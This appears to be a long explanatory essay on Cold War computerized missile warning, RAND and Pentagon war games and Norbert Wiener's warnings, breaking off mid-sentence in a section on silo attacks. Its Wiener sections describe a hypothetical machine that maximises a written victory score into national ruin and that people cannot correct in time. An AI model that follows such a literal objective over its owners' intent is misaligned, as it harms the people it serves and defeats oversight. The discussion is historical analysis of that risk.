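# Cold War warnings about computerized war games and automated nuclear decisions, and what the false alarms showed

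## How computers entered nuclear warning and war planning

Between about 1950 and 1980, the United States came to rely on computers to warn of nuclear attack and to plan for nuclear war. Computers in the warning system gathered signals from radars and satellites, worked out whether bombers or missiles were on their way, and sent the result to commanders. Planners used computers to calculate how a war might go, so that officers and officials could decide which weapons to buy and how to use them. No country had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so nobody could check the calculations against experience. Scientists, strategists, government auditors and novelists warned that such machines would carry out their instructions too literally, and too fast for people to stop them. A series of false alarms in the American missile warning system between 1960 and 1980 tested some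 of their claims.

### Deterrence and the need for warning

American policy rested on deterrence, the prevention of an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable losses in return. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Department of Defense, traces the adoption of deterrence as national strategy to the first years after the Second World War. According to this history, the United States had little ability to carry out its threat of retaliation until after 1950, because atomic bombs were scarce and the Air Force had few aircraft and crews able to deliver them.

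A threat to retaliate deters an attack only if the retaliating forces can survive it. In the 1950s those forces were mostly bombers, which are much easier to destroy on the ground than in the air. Deterrence therefore came to depend on warning of an attack. In the early 1960s, according to Wainstein and colleagues, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the bombers and later the land-based missiles, kept half its bomber force ready to take off within 15 minutes. Under a rule known as positive control, crews would turn back unless they received a verified order to continue, so they could take off even if the alarm was uncertain.

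Researchers at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, have found that by the mid-1950s American commanders assumed that signs of an impending Soviet attack would call for a quick American strike first. They also planned for riding out an attack.

### SAGE and the defence against bombers

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years before American intelligence expected it. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who advised the Air Force, visited a radar station and found equipment left over from the war and operators with minimal training. He then led a committee on air defence. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the research centre that grew out of the committee, its members reasoned that a bomber could cross the Arctic at high altitude, then fly low for about the last tenth of its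 journey and pass beneath the beams of the widely spaced radars. The remedy was to place many radars close together, but a person or machine then had to combine all their signals while the bombers were still in the air.

The existing alternative was the Ground Observer Corps, which the historian Paul Edwards described in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public lecture with two engineers who had worked on air defence. At its peak, the corps had 305,000 volunteers, who searched the sky with binoculars from 8,000 posts and telephoned their sightings to the nearest air base. Edwards thought the reports almost worthless, since the bombers would have arrived before anyone could verify them. Wainstein and colleagues saw some value in the corps because the posts that volunteers staffed around the clock gave some coverage at low altitude, where the radars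 gave none.

Valley's committee turned instead to Whirlwind, an experimental MIT computer that had begun as the controller for a flight simulator. In September 1950 the team sent radar signals down a telephone line to Whirlwind, and a passing aircraft appeared on its screen. The Air Force developed this into the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, a network of more than twenty computer centres across the United States and into Canada. The New York sector opened first, in June 1958, and the basic network was complete by the end of 1961. An early plan put the cost at $1.128 billion. The lecture's organisers gave a final figure of $8 billion in 1964 dollars, though the two sums may not cover the same things.

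The system was only semi-automatic, as its name indicated, and an Air Force film screened at the lecture shows how the work was divided between people and the computer. The computer turned radar signals into tracks on a screen. Operators decided whether a track was hostile, and an officer decided whether to send fighters. The computer then sent steering signals directly to the fighters while another officer supervised.

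The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of Arctic radar stations finished in 1957, was meant to give at least two hours' notice of a supersonic bomber attack. In its first big test, in 1958, the Strategic Air Command flew 73 sorties against the line, and the radars detected every one. But the automatic alarm on the main search radar went off some 9,750 times, and the testers judged only 14 percent of the alarms genuine. On a second type of radar, false alarms came as often as four a minute, until the operators lost confidence in the device.

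### Missiles and the new warning systems

By the time SAGE was fully working, the main threat had moved from aircraft to missiles, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961, concluded that much of the bomber warning network was obsolete or of marginal value, because an enemy would strike with missiles first and their arrival would signal war long before any bomber came within range.

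An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and a missile from a submarine off the coast took less. The United States had no working defence against either, so warning was useful only for getting the bombers off the ground and giving the president some time to decide.

The first system built to warn of a missile attack was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Its giant radars began operating at Thule in Greenland in September 1960, followed by others at Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. The radars could detect missiles some 3,000 miles away, and computers used their data to estimate how many warheads were coming and roughly where and when they would land. BMEWS faced north and could not cover submarines off the American coasts, so the Air Force converted eight SAGE radars to search for missiles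 launched from them. From 1971, satellites with infrared sensors could also detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, so a warning could begin within minutes of launch, well before the missile rose into the view of BMEWS.

| System | In service | What it detected | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEW Line | 1957 | Bombers crossing the Arctic | Two hours or more (design aim) |
| BMEWS | From 1960 | ICBMs from the north | About 15 minutes |
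| Coastal radars | Partly in the late 1960s, fully in 1971 | Missiles from submarines | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Infrared satellites | From 1971 | Heat of rocket motors | 25 to 30 minutes for ICBMs |

All of this information went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters whose command post moved into a complex under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in 1966. NORAD began linking the separate warning systems into one network in 1972, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In 1979 it began using a new set of computers, the 427M system, which had three parts. The first handled communications, formatting and relaying every incoming and outgoing message. The second processed warning data for display, and the third tracked objects in orbit. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditors at the General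 Accounting Office (GAO) called the communications part the most critical because everything else depended on it.

### From sensor to launch order

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how the warning chain then worked. Suppose a Soviet ICBM has just left its silo.

A satellite detected a rocket's heat, and computers compared its infrared pattern with patterns from earlier Soviet launches. Doubtful detections were routine because other events in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar, and engineers had to keep the system sensitive enough not to miss a real launch. Several minutes later, the BMEWS radars were expected to pick up the missile. The designers wanted both kinds of evidence because a natural event that resembled a rocket's heat was unlikely to also show up on radar as a solid object.

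The data then went to four command posts: NORAD, SAC headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newer coastal radars, called Pave Paws, sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor, including BMEWS, sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed them and forwarded the results. Wainstein and colleagues record that in 1960 Air Force headquarters rejected a plan to send BMEWS raid information directly to SAC. Officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon therefore depended on NORAD's computers for much of their warning information.

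Up to this point the process was largely automatic, but people had to judge what the data meant. If the signals suggested a threat or were ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts joined a telephone call, the missile display conference, and NORAD's commander decided whether a threat existed. In 1979 there were 78 such calls to assess possible threats to North America, besides 1,544 routine ones. If the commander thought an attack possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and preparations to protect the forces could begin. The last level, the missile attack conference, would add the president, but nobody had called one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980.

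Only the president could then order a nuclear strike. A handbook set out his choices in advance: whether to hit nuclear forces alone, other military targets as well, or cities and industry too, and which countries to include or spare. His order would go through the military command system to bomber, missile and submarine crews. Exercises in the 1960s had shown how little he might know about an incoming attack. Leaders knew roughly how many warheads were coming, roughly when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had fired them.

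Writers disagree about how much the people in this chain really decided. Edwards argues in *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of *The Closed World* (1996), that the speed and scale of nuclear war displaced human decisions and forced commanders to rely on plans fixed in advance. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country depended on computers but "we are not controlled by them", because trained people judged the data at every step. Their own evidence partly supports both views. No machine could launch a weapon, but until the middle of 1980 SAC's duty officer had little to decide, having been instructed to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack without first comparing NORAD's message with the direct readings from the sensors.

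### RAND, war games and models

Computers entered war planning by a separate route, through research that the Air Force funded. The Air Force came out of the Second World War with atomic bombs and, as Wainstein and colleagues put it, astonishingly little planning for how to use them. It had also seen what civilian scientists could contribute to a war, and it wanted to keep some of them at work in peacetime. In 1946 it began paying for a research group, Project RAND (from "research and development"), at the Douglas Aircraft Company in California. Two years later the group became an independent non-profit corporation, with the Air Force still its main customer. RAND's mathematicians, engineers, economists and social scientists studied which weapons to buy, where to base them and how a nuclear war might unfold. RAND was also one of the contractors on SAGE.

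Three tools associated with RAND are easy to confuse. A war game is an exercise in which players, a computer or both act out a conflict under set rules, with some way of judging the outcome. A simulation model is a set of equations or programmed rules that computes the course of a battle or campaign from assumed inputs. Game theory is a branch of mathematics used to work out, without anyone having to play a game, what each side should choose when its result also depends on the other side's choice.

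An invented example shows how a war game differs from a simulation. An air force has two bases, one worth three times as much as the other, and enough fighters to protect only one. The enemy can raid one base, and the raid succeeds only if the fighters are at the other. In a war game, officers would play the two sides, make their choices and argue over the result. A simulation would start from a particular raid and compute the losses from assumed speeds and hit rates.

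Game theory is a way to find each side's best choice. Let *p* be the chance that the defender guards the large base. A raid on that base gains the enemy 3(1 − *p*) on average, and a raid on the small one gains *p*. The defender does best when these are equal, at *p* = 3/4. By the same reasoning, the enemy should raid the large base only one time in four. The answer is exact and slightly surprising, but it depends entirely on someone's assumption that the large base is worth three times as much as the small one.

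### What the critics feared

The warnings about these machines came from people who often disagreed with one another about the Cold War, but the same six fears recur in them:

- A machine told to win would follow the written definition of winning, even where its owners wanted something else.
- Planners who worked with models every day would start to treat the results as facts about a real war.
- The time between detection and impact would become too short for judgement, above all if missiles were to leave on warning alone, before anything had exploded.
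- A government anxious to make its threat believable would connect the sensors directly to the weapons and take people out of the chain.
- A technical fault would send out an attack that nobody could call back.
- Officers and officials would hide behind the machine, so that when a decision went wrong no person would answer for it.

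## Norbert Wiener's warning about machines that win by the rules

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned that a computer could follow its program correctly, win a nuclear war by the program's rules, and destroy its own country in the process. People would have to define winning in advance, for a kind of war that nobody had fought, and the machine would work towards whatever they had written.

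Wiener had helped create the field that worried him. During the Second World War he worked on a mathematical theory of prediction meant to make anti-aircraft fire more effective, and he later gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in machines and living things. After the war he refused further military work. His biographer Steve Heims, in an introduction to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), writes that most of his scientific colleagues considered him at best an eccentric outside mathematics.

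Wiener's 1954 revision of that book contains an early version of the warning. He sharpened it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, and expanded on it in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion.

### From chess to government

In the 1954 edition, Wiener discussed chess-playing machines before turning to war. He had proposed a machine that would examine every possible line of play two moves ahead, score the resulting positions by a fairly simple method, and choose the best. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had improved the design by including control of the board and the protection of pieces in the score. Shannon also suggested that such a machine might be a first step towards one that could evaluate military situations and pick the best move. Wiener told his readers to take this seriously, because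 game theory had already made a deep impression in Washington.

Wiener also quoted at length from a review of his earlier book *Cybernetics* that Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect data on such things as production and public opinion and work out the state's best decision, as if politics were a game and the state its best-informed player. He did not expect such a machine soon, because the rules of human affairs are incomplete and change in response to how the game is played.

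Wiener agreed that the machine was far too crude to take control of anybody. He was more afraid that a small group of people would use such a machine to control the rest, or that leaders would think so mechanically that they hardly needed one. He believed that policy-makers on both sides of the Cold War already worked this way. His evidence was thin. He wrote that government agencies were bent on using game theory for military purposes but did not name any, and he inferred the Soviet approach from Soviet conduct.

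Wiener thought Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism interested him, though he had no particular interest in the music.

### What the checkers program showed

By 1960 Wiener could cite a working example, a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. In *God and Golem*, Wiener explained in simplified form how such a program works. It computes a figure of merit for each legal move by multiplying several features of the position, such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, by weights and adding the results. It plays the move with the highest figure. From time to time it stops playing and reviews past games to find weights that would have given higher figures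 to the positions that occurred mostly in won games. It then resumes play with the new weights.

Wiener mentioned 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as two possible sets of weights for command, mobility and pieces. As an invented example, suppose an attacking move rates 3, 1 and 1 on these features, and a waiting move rates 2, 3 and 2. With weights of 9:4:4, the attacking move scores 27 + 4 + 4 = 35 and the waiting move 18 + 12 + 8 = 38, so the program waits. With weights of 10:3:2, the totals are 35 and 33, so it attacks. Tricks that an opponent had learned to use against the program's old habits would no longer work.

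After a day or so of practice, the program could beat Samuel fairly consistently. Samuel said he was no expert, and with a little more instruction and practice he could beat it again. Wiener still thought the program's wins discredited the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He reasoned that if Samuel had foreseen everything his program would do, Samuel should have had no difficulty defeating it.

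The program could change its weights but not what counted as a win. This does no harm in checkers, because the rules clearly settle who has won, and a player who sets out to win wants nothing else from the game. Wiener thought that a machine could learn any task that had a clear and objective test of success. Without such a test, the task would be like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning. Anyone who wanted a machine to learn war would first have to define victory as exactly as the rules of checkers do.

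### Training a machine for a war nobody has fought

Wiener first gave the 1960 article as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. The historian Sungook Hong, in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), treats it as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines in that decade.

Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A learning machine improves by studying a record of past games, and there was no such record of nuclear wars. Fighting enough of them to create one would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons were also changing so fast that the record would be out of date by the time it was complete. The machine would therefore have to learn from a war game, much as officers do.

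A war game needs a rule for what counts as a win. If that rule did not match what the country really wanted, Wiener warned, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its own survival. In 1964 he added that the machine would pursue victory even to the extermination of its own side unless the programmers had explicitly made survival part of the definition of victory.

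Wiener put the point more plainly in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published in February 1964. He said people had better be sure that their criterion for winning was what they really wanted and "not a formalization" of it. Otherwise, he warned, they could make a computer that would technically win the war and destroy everything.

Wiener acknowledged that armies had trained on artificial games for centuries without this result, and that the rules of the games had always lagged behind real war. But armies had also had veterans who knew from experience what a game left out, and nuclear war had none. People could only guess at the hunger, disease and collapse of morale that would follow, and Wiener suspected that they would underestimate them. Whoever predicted the least damage could pose as a patriot, while a finding that nuclear war made no sense would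 threaten the jobs of generals and admirals and the market of the missile companies. He gave no example of anyone shading an estimate for such reasons, but his account makes it easier to see how intelligent people could design a scoring system that left out something as obvious as national survival.

### The Monkey's Paw

Wiener repeatedly explained this kind of literal obedience with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. As Wiener retells it, a sergeant-major brings home from India a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. An English father takes the paw and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works tells the parents that their son has died in an accident and that the company, without accepting responsibility, is offering them £200. They wish for their son back, hear a knock in the dark, and use the last wish to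 send his ghost away.

The father's wish corresponds to the victory criterion. He does not add that he would rather have his son than the money, because no one would think to say so. A friend would understand that without being told, but the paw grants the wish exactly as he words it. Similarly, a programmer who sets a machine to win a war game may not think to specify that the country must survive.

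The comparison is imperfect. In the story, a holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, so the wish is granted with some malice, though a family could get £200 in many harmless ways. A computer needs no malice to cause harm in a nuclear war, because the attack that does the most damage to the enemy is also likely to provoke the heaviest reply. A machine that scores policies mainly by the enemy's losses will therefore tend to choose ones that are ruinous at home.

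Wiener changed his mind about which machines the story fitted. In 1954 he applied it to machines that could not learn, which he called completely literal-minded. A learning machine reminded him more of the genie that a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *Thousand and One Nights*, because it would make its own decisions and nobody could be sure of liking them. By 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. Samuel's program may have contributed to this change, since it worked out its own way of playing but only to reach a goal that someone else had set.

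### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Two countries at war have 100 cities each, and a machine must choose among three policies for one of the countries. Its programmers have set it to maximise *E* − *O*, where *E* is the number of enemy cities destroyed and *O* is the number of that country's own cities destroyed.

| Policy | Enemy cities lost (*E*) | Own cities lost (*O*) | Score (*E* − *O*) | Own losses 25 or fewer? |
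|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in kind, then stop | 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Limited strike | 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| All-out strike | 95 | 80 | 15 | No |

The all-out strike has the highest score, so the machine selects it, and the country using it loses four-fifths of its cities. If the programmers add a survival condition that rejects any policy that would lose the country more than 25 cities, the machine selects the limited strike instead.

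Small changes to the rule matter as much as the survival condition. If the programmers had divided *E* by *O* instead of subtracting, the limited strike would have scored highest from the start, at 1.5 against about 1.19 for the all-out strike. If they had set the survival limit at 15 cities instead of 25, the machine would have replied in kind and stopped. The programmers cannot determine from the mathematics which formula or limit is right. Many people would also deny that a country with 20 ruined cities had won.

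### Why nobody can list every condition

A count of cities does not solve the problem, because it leaves out the countryside, the food supply in the following winter, the fallout on neutral neighbours and whether any government remains to make peace. The programmers could write a condition for each of these, but only if they thought of it before the war.

They would also need reliable figures. Suppose fallout and hunger after a limited strike would ruin ten more of the country's own cities than anyone had assumed. The country would lose 30 cities, too many to meet the survival condition, but the machine would still choose the strike because its figure for the losses is 20.

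A thorough search makes it more dangerous to leave out a condition. Someone comparing three policies by hand will probably notice if one is absurd, but a machine comparing thousands will tend to find policies that meet every written condition by sacrificing something unwritten, because the sacrifice doesn't lower their score. For instance, it might save cities by placing missile bases so that the enemy's warheads fall on farmland.

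Wiener thought that the trouble lay in the limits of human foresight. People usually look only some way ahead and deal with new difficulties as they come up. The designers of a machine that pursues a goal by itself have to foresee every step. (He distrusted fail-safe devices for a similar reason, since they are of little use against a danger that nobody has recognised.)

Wiener met the same difficulty in machine translation, where a machine that learned would need some test of a good translation. One possible test was to have one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translate it back, then check whether the result was recognisably equivalent to the original. Wiener thought a good translation must pass this test, but a bad one might too. He did not believe linguists could write a complete set of rules in the foreseeable future, so he recommended that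 an expert human translator correct the machine as a teacher corrects pupils. This works for translation because experts can recognise a good one, but by Wiener's own account nuclear war had no such experts.

### Correcting a badly stated wish

People often state their wishes badly, usually without great harm. Wiener explained this by feedback. Someone working towards a goal compares the results so far with what he expected, and he can turn back if he does not like them. The risk of harm grows when the machine makes the comparison itself and nobody can inspect it until the end. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

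Being able to stop a machine is no use to someone who does not know when to stop it. In 1960 Wiener compared a machine's owners to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. The patient's muscles may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Although the owner can stop production at any time, he could go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

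People would have very little chance to correct such a mistake in a nuclear war. In the worked example, an officer who carried out the all-out strike in stages might well stop after losing ten cities. A machine would continue because, by its score, the war was going well. Events would also move too fast for people to follow. Wiener concluded that if nobody could interfere once the machine had started, its owners had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

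### The gadget worshiper

Wiener partly blamed the wish to hand such a decision to a machine on a type he called the gadget worshiper, an engineer or organiser of engineers who has no patience with people because they are unreliable and unpredictable. He surrounds himself with meek subordinates and is delighted to find a machine that is quick and does whatever he tells it to. Wiener knew the type best from American business, but he thought it existed under communism too.

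He also suspected a less respectable motive, the wish to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device that one does not fully understand but that seems objective. Wiener saw the same motive in castaways who draw lots to decide which of them to eat first, in the practice of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, and in Adolf Eichmann's defence at his trial. He was certain that the official who pushed the button in an atomic war would ease his conscience in this way.

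Wiener admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case, and he offered no example from the armed forces. The idea does not really depend on computers. In 1954 he had written that bureaus, armies and corporations could be machines of flesh and blood, which would never give the right answers to people who asked the wrong questions. An officer can use a rule book as easily as a computer to try to avoid responsibility, but Wiener held that the responsibility would come back to him in the end either way.

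Wiener still saw a use for military computing. He told U.S. News & World Report that the country needed systems to show what would happen if it pushed the button under many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it. People would still make the decision, using what such a machine showed them.

### Arthur Samuel's reply

Samuel, whose checkers program had been Wiener's main example, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel was just as firm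 that the new field was no threat to man.

Some of this is right. In his 1960 article Wiener had revived the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's fear that machines might take control of mankind, and compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his duller Roman master. The comparison is misleading if a machine, unlike a slave, has no purposes of its own. On originality, the two men were partly arguing about different things. A program can surprise its programmer and still do only what follows from his rules, much as a theorem can surprise the mathematician who chose the axioms.

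The argument about the war game still holds, because it does not require the machine to have a will. In the worked example, the programmers intended their country to survive the war, but they specified *E* − *O*. The all-out strike follows from that specification by arithmetic, and everything in the calculation came from the programmers, as Samuel said it must. But Samuel treats what they intended and what they specified as the same when he uses the phrase "as specified in advance." He was right that the programmers would be responsible for the result, but their being responsible is no reason to expect the result to be good.

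Mark Halpern, a later writer who shares Samuel's view of machines, concedes the point. In an essay for The American Scholar, he insists that computers have no minds or wills and that responsibility always lies with a programmer, a user or a commander. But he warns that robots will do what people have told them to do, which may not be what people want, and that they could do something disastrous if the designer has overlooked a critical factor. He adds that nobody could be expected to correct the mistake at the last minute in a system as complex as missile defence.

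Samuel came close to agreeing. In draft comments for the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and accused those who followed him of blaming the computer for human failings. But in the same comments he endorsed Wiener's statement, from a 1952 paper Samuel considered more level-headed, that the machine's dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. A badly written victory criterion fits that description well. Wiener still held this view in 1964, when he told U.S. News & World Report that if people let machines outsmart them, it would be suicide, not assassination.

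Samuel could have challenged Wiener's factual claims more strongly. In 1960 Wiener wrote only that learning machines were "probably" already in use in this field, and four years later he said he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and the Soviet Union were toying with the idea. He had avoided military work since World War II, and when he warned about war games, he did not identify an actual game or its rule for winning.

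## How war games and computer models worked at RAND and the Pentagon

In the political games that RAND and the Pentagon ran in the 1950s and 1960s, people made all the moves and nobody kept score. Wiener, by contrast, imagined a machine that would learn war from a game with a written rule for winning. Planners at RAND and the Pentagon used computers to calculate the losses that would follow from a given attack, and then compared the results.

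| Kind | What goes in | How it runs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map game | A map, two forces and each team's orders | Umpires settle each clash by rule book, dice or judgement | Ground gained, losses and usually a winner |
| Political game | A written crisis and teams playing governments | Teams write down their moves, and umpires rule on them | A record of the crisis and a discussion afterwards |
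| Pentagon crisis game | A written crisis and officials from several agencies | Teams make a few moves over several days, and a control group rules on them | A report for senior officials |
| Computer campaign model | Numbers for forces, targets, accuracy and reliability | A program calculates each stage of the fighting | Estimated losses on both sides |

### Map games and their umpires

The map game came from Prussia, where in 1811 a war counsellor named Reisswitz built a table with model terrain and used blocks to represent military units. Each side gave its orders to an umpire, who moved the blocks and told each side only what its commanders would have known. The umpire looked up the likely range of losses for the distance and terrain, then rolled a die for the exact figure.

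In a "rigid" war game, the rules decide the outcome, while in a "free" game an umpire decides it from experience. A rigid game treats the same move the same way every time, but it can't handle a move the rules leave out. A free game can, though the result is only as good as the umpire's judgement. *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), a paper for the Army War College, noted that free games had become more common but that war games still dealt mainly with tactics. Even the Naval War College's electronic simulator, which sped up moves and scoring, was limited to problems smaller than a whole war.

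### The political game at RAND

Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier of RAND's Social Science Division wanted to study foreign affairs in a similar way. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), they explained that their division had spent the previous five years developing a game in which teams played governments. According to Bloomfield, the German army had already held large political and military games in the 1930s. In the summer of 1941, Japanese planners gamed their coming attack on the United States and apparently used the results to speed up their preparations.

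Bloomfield, who ran similar games at MIT, described the procedure. The organisers wrote a scenario, often as a series of invented press reports that built up to a crisis. Each team wrote down its goals and how it expected events to unfold. Teams submitted every move in writing, and umpires ruled on whether it was plausible before it took effect. At RAND, a "nature" team added new facts and stirred up trouble elsewhere in the world when play got slow. An hour of play could represent a week or a month. Afterwards the teams revealed and critiqued their strategies, which most players considered the most valuable part.

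RAND's experimenters at first tried to put numbers on political and economic factors and to score the strategies. They gave this up early because they thought a formal payoff would oversimplify the world and confuse their judgement of the strategies. Wiener had a similar worry about scores, but RAND responded by continuing the games without them.

In the autumn of 1958, ten teams of scholars and officials spent three days at Endicott House, an MIT conference centre, playing out a crisis that began with a coup against the Polish government. Bloomfield had thought a game about such a dangerous place might end within five minutes if either side had no choice but to use its strategic forces. It did not end that way, and he concluded that such a crisis need not lead to war if the players behave as the real governments probably would.

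### The case for gaming

Goldhamer and Speier claimed that political games were useful for education, for testing a strategy before using it in a real situation, and for finding problems that needed more research. Bloomfield was most confident about education. Young officers rarely saw how much politics and economics counted in big decisions, and a game made them act as diplomats. He once cast a very anti-American foreign student as the American Secretary of State, and the student finished the game grudgingly admiring the real Secretary.

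Bloomfield thought experienced planners benefited from war games mainly because they had to act on their own assumptions against an opponent who did not share them. A planner working alone has no such opponent, and colleagues in a meeting are usually trying to agree. Senior scholars told him that during a game they had noticed things they had missed in their own specialities.

Bloomfield was much more doubtful about prediction. Some games had come close to later events. In a 1956 RAND game, players had the NATO allies quarrel over using force against Nasser's Egypt, and in 1958 MIT students anticipated the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria. But the umpires of the Algerian game had questioned whether such a revolt was plausible, and stricter umpires might have ruled it out. Bloomfield also doubted that Americans could reliably play people from very different cultures. He suggested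 giving the same problem to a game, an ordinary planning group and "one mad genius in a closet", then comparing the answers. Without such a comparison, the case for gaming rested mostly on what the players said about it.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The Joint War Games Agency ran much the same type of game for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its SIGMA series, played from 1962 to 1967, dealt with the growing war in Vietnam. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run.

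The archive summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964. Three teams of about 15 people made two moves, with free adjudication, meaning that judgement rather than a rule book settled the results. The players were working-level officials from the military, the State Department and the CIA. SIGMA II-64, later that year, drew top officials, including national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, CIA director John McCone and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force.

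The American team usually tried to bomb North Vietnam until it stopped supporting the Viet Cong, the insurgents in the South, but this failed in game after game. In the 1964 games, the experts playing North Vietnam answered limited bombing by sending large numbers of soldiers south, and the American team then had to commit ground troops. According to the historian H. R. McMaster, quoted in the blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009), after five years of imagined fighting the United States had 500,000 troops in South Vietnam and little hope of success. The real war required about that many by the end of 1967, according to the Hoover Institution (2024), which holds many of the SIGMA records.

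A CIA officer quoted in *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* complained of "facile assumptions" among those at the April game that attacks on the North would make its leaders call off the insurgency, so the players do not seem simply to have acted out a shared belief that bombing would fail. But the outcome still depended on the judgement of the people who played Hanoi and those who ruled on the moves. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war-gaming programme, has warned against judging a game by whether it predicted the future.

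Some players took the results seriously. Schneider and Ganz found that McCone and George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, both lost confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk to ask why they were considering air attacks that had proved ineffective in a recent game. Others, including LeMay and Bundy, dismissed the games as useless or biased and complained that they gave too little weight to airpower. Defense Secretary McNamara thought the games overemphasised human emotions at the expense of rational calculations of damage.

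It is unclear whether President Lyndon Johnson saw the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara. But Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reported that Robert Johnson, a former State Department official, believed the president had read them. Robert Johnson had led a secret study of bombing in 1964 that included a Pentagon game, probably one of the SIGMA series, and he had been assured that the report went to the highest levels. He thought reading it might have changed little, because his committee predicted that bombing would fail but could not suggest another strategy that would prevent a communist victory, and policy-makers felt they had no alternative.

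### Lanchester's equations

McNamara preferred calculations of damage, which a computer campaign model could produce by working through the fighting in stages. For a missile attack, it might calculate how many missiles leave their silos, how many reach their targets, and what the other side has left to fire back.

For battles between armies or air forces, modellers often used equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester had published during the First World War. Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting. Let *b* be the number of Red units that one Blue unit destroys in an hour, and *r* the number of Blue units that one Red unit destroys. Then

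d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*.

In words, Blue's hourly losses are the number of Red units multiplied by how fast each one kills. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a rule that holds throughout the battle, where *B*₀ and *R*₀ are the starting numbers:

*b*(*B*₀² − *B*²) = *r*(*R*₀² − *R*²).

Suppose 1,000 Blue tanks fight 600 equally good Red tanks until Red has none left. Then *B*² = 1,000² − 600² = 640,000, so Blue has lost 200 tanks and still has 800. Red could fight to a draw only if each of its tanks were (1,000/600)², or about 2.8, times as effective as a Blue one. The equations assume that every tank can fire at the enemy all the time and that nobody retreats. A model of a whole campaign might repeat the calculation for each part of the front, hour by hour, moving the line as one side weakened.

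### Monte Carlo simulation

Lanchester's equations always give the same answer for the same inputs, though luck matters in a real battle. Monte Carlo simulation, which scientists at Los Alamos developed in the 1940s and named after the casino, accounts for chance. Suppose a missile has a 95 percent chance of destroying its target. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the target as destroyed if the number is below 0.95. It does the same for every other missile, records the total damage, then simulates the war again with new random numbers. After several hundred runs, planners can see the average result and how much the results vary by chance.

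Both methods were consistent in a way that umpires could not be. A program applies the same rules to every plan, so an umpire's mood can't affect which plan does better. The modeller must also write down every assumption as a number or a rule, which a colleague can then challenge.

### One warhead for each silo

An attack on missile silos shows how much one of those numbers can matter. The usual formula for the chance that a single warhead destroys a silo is

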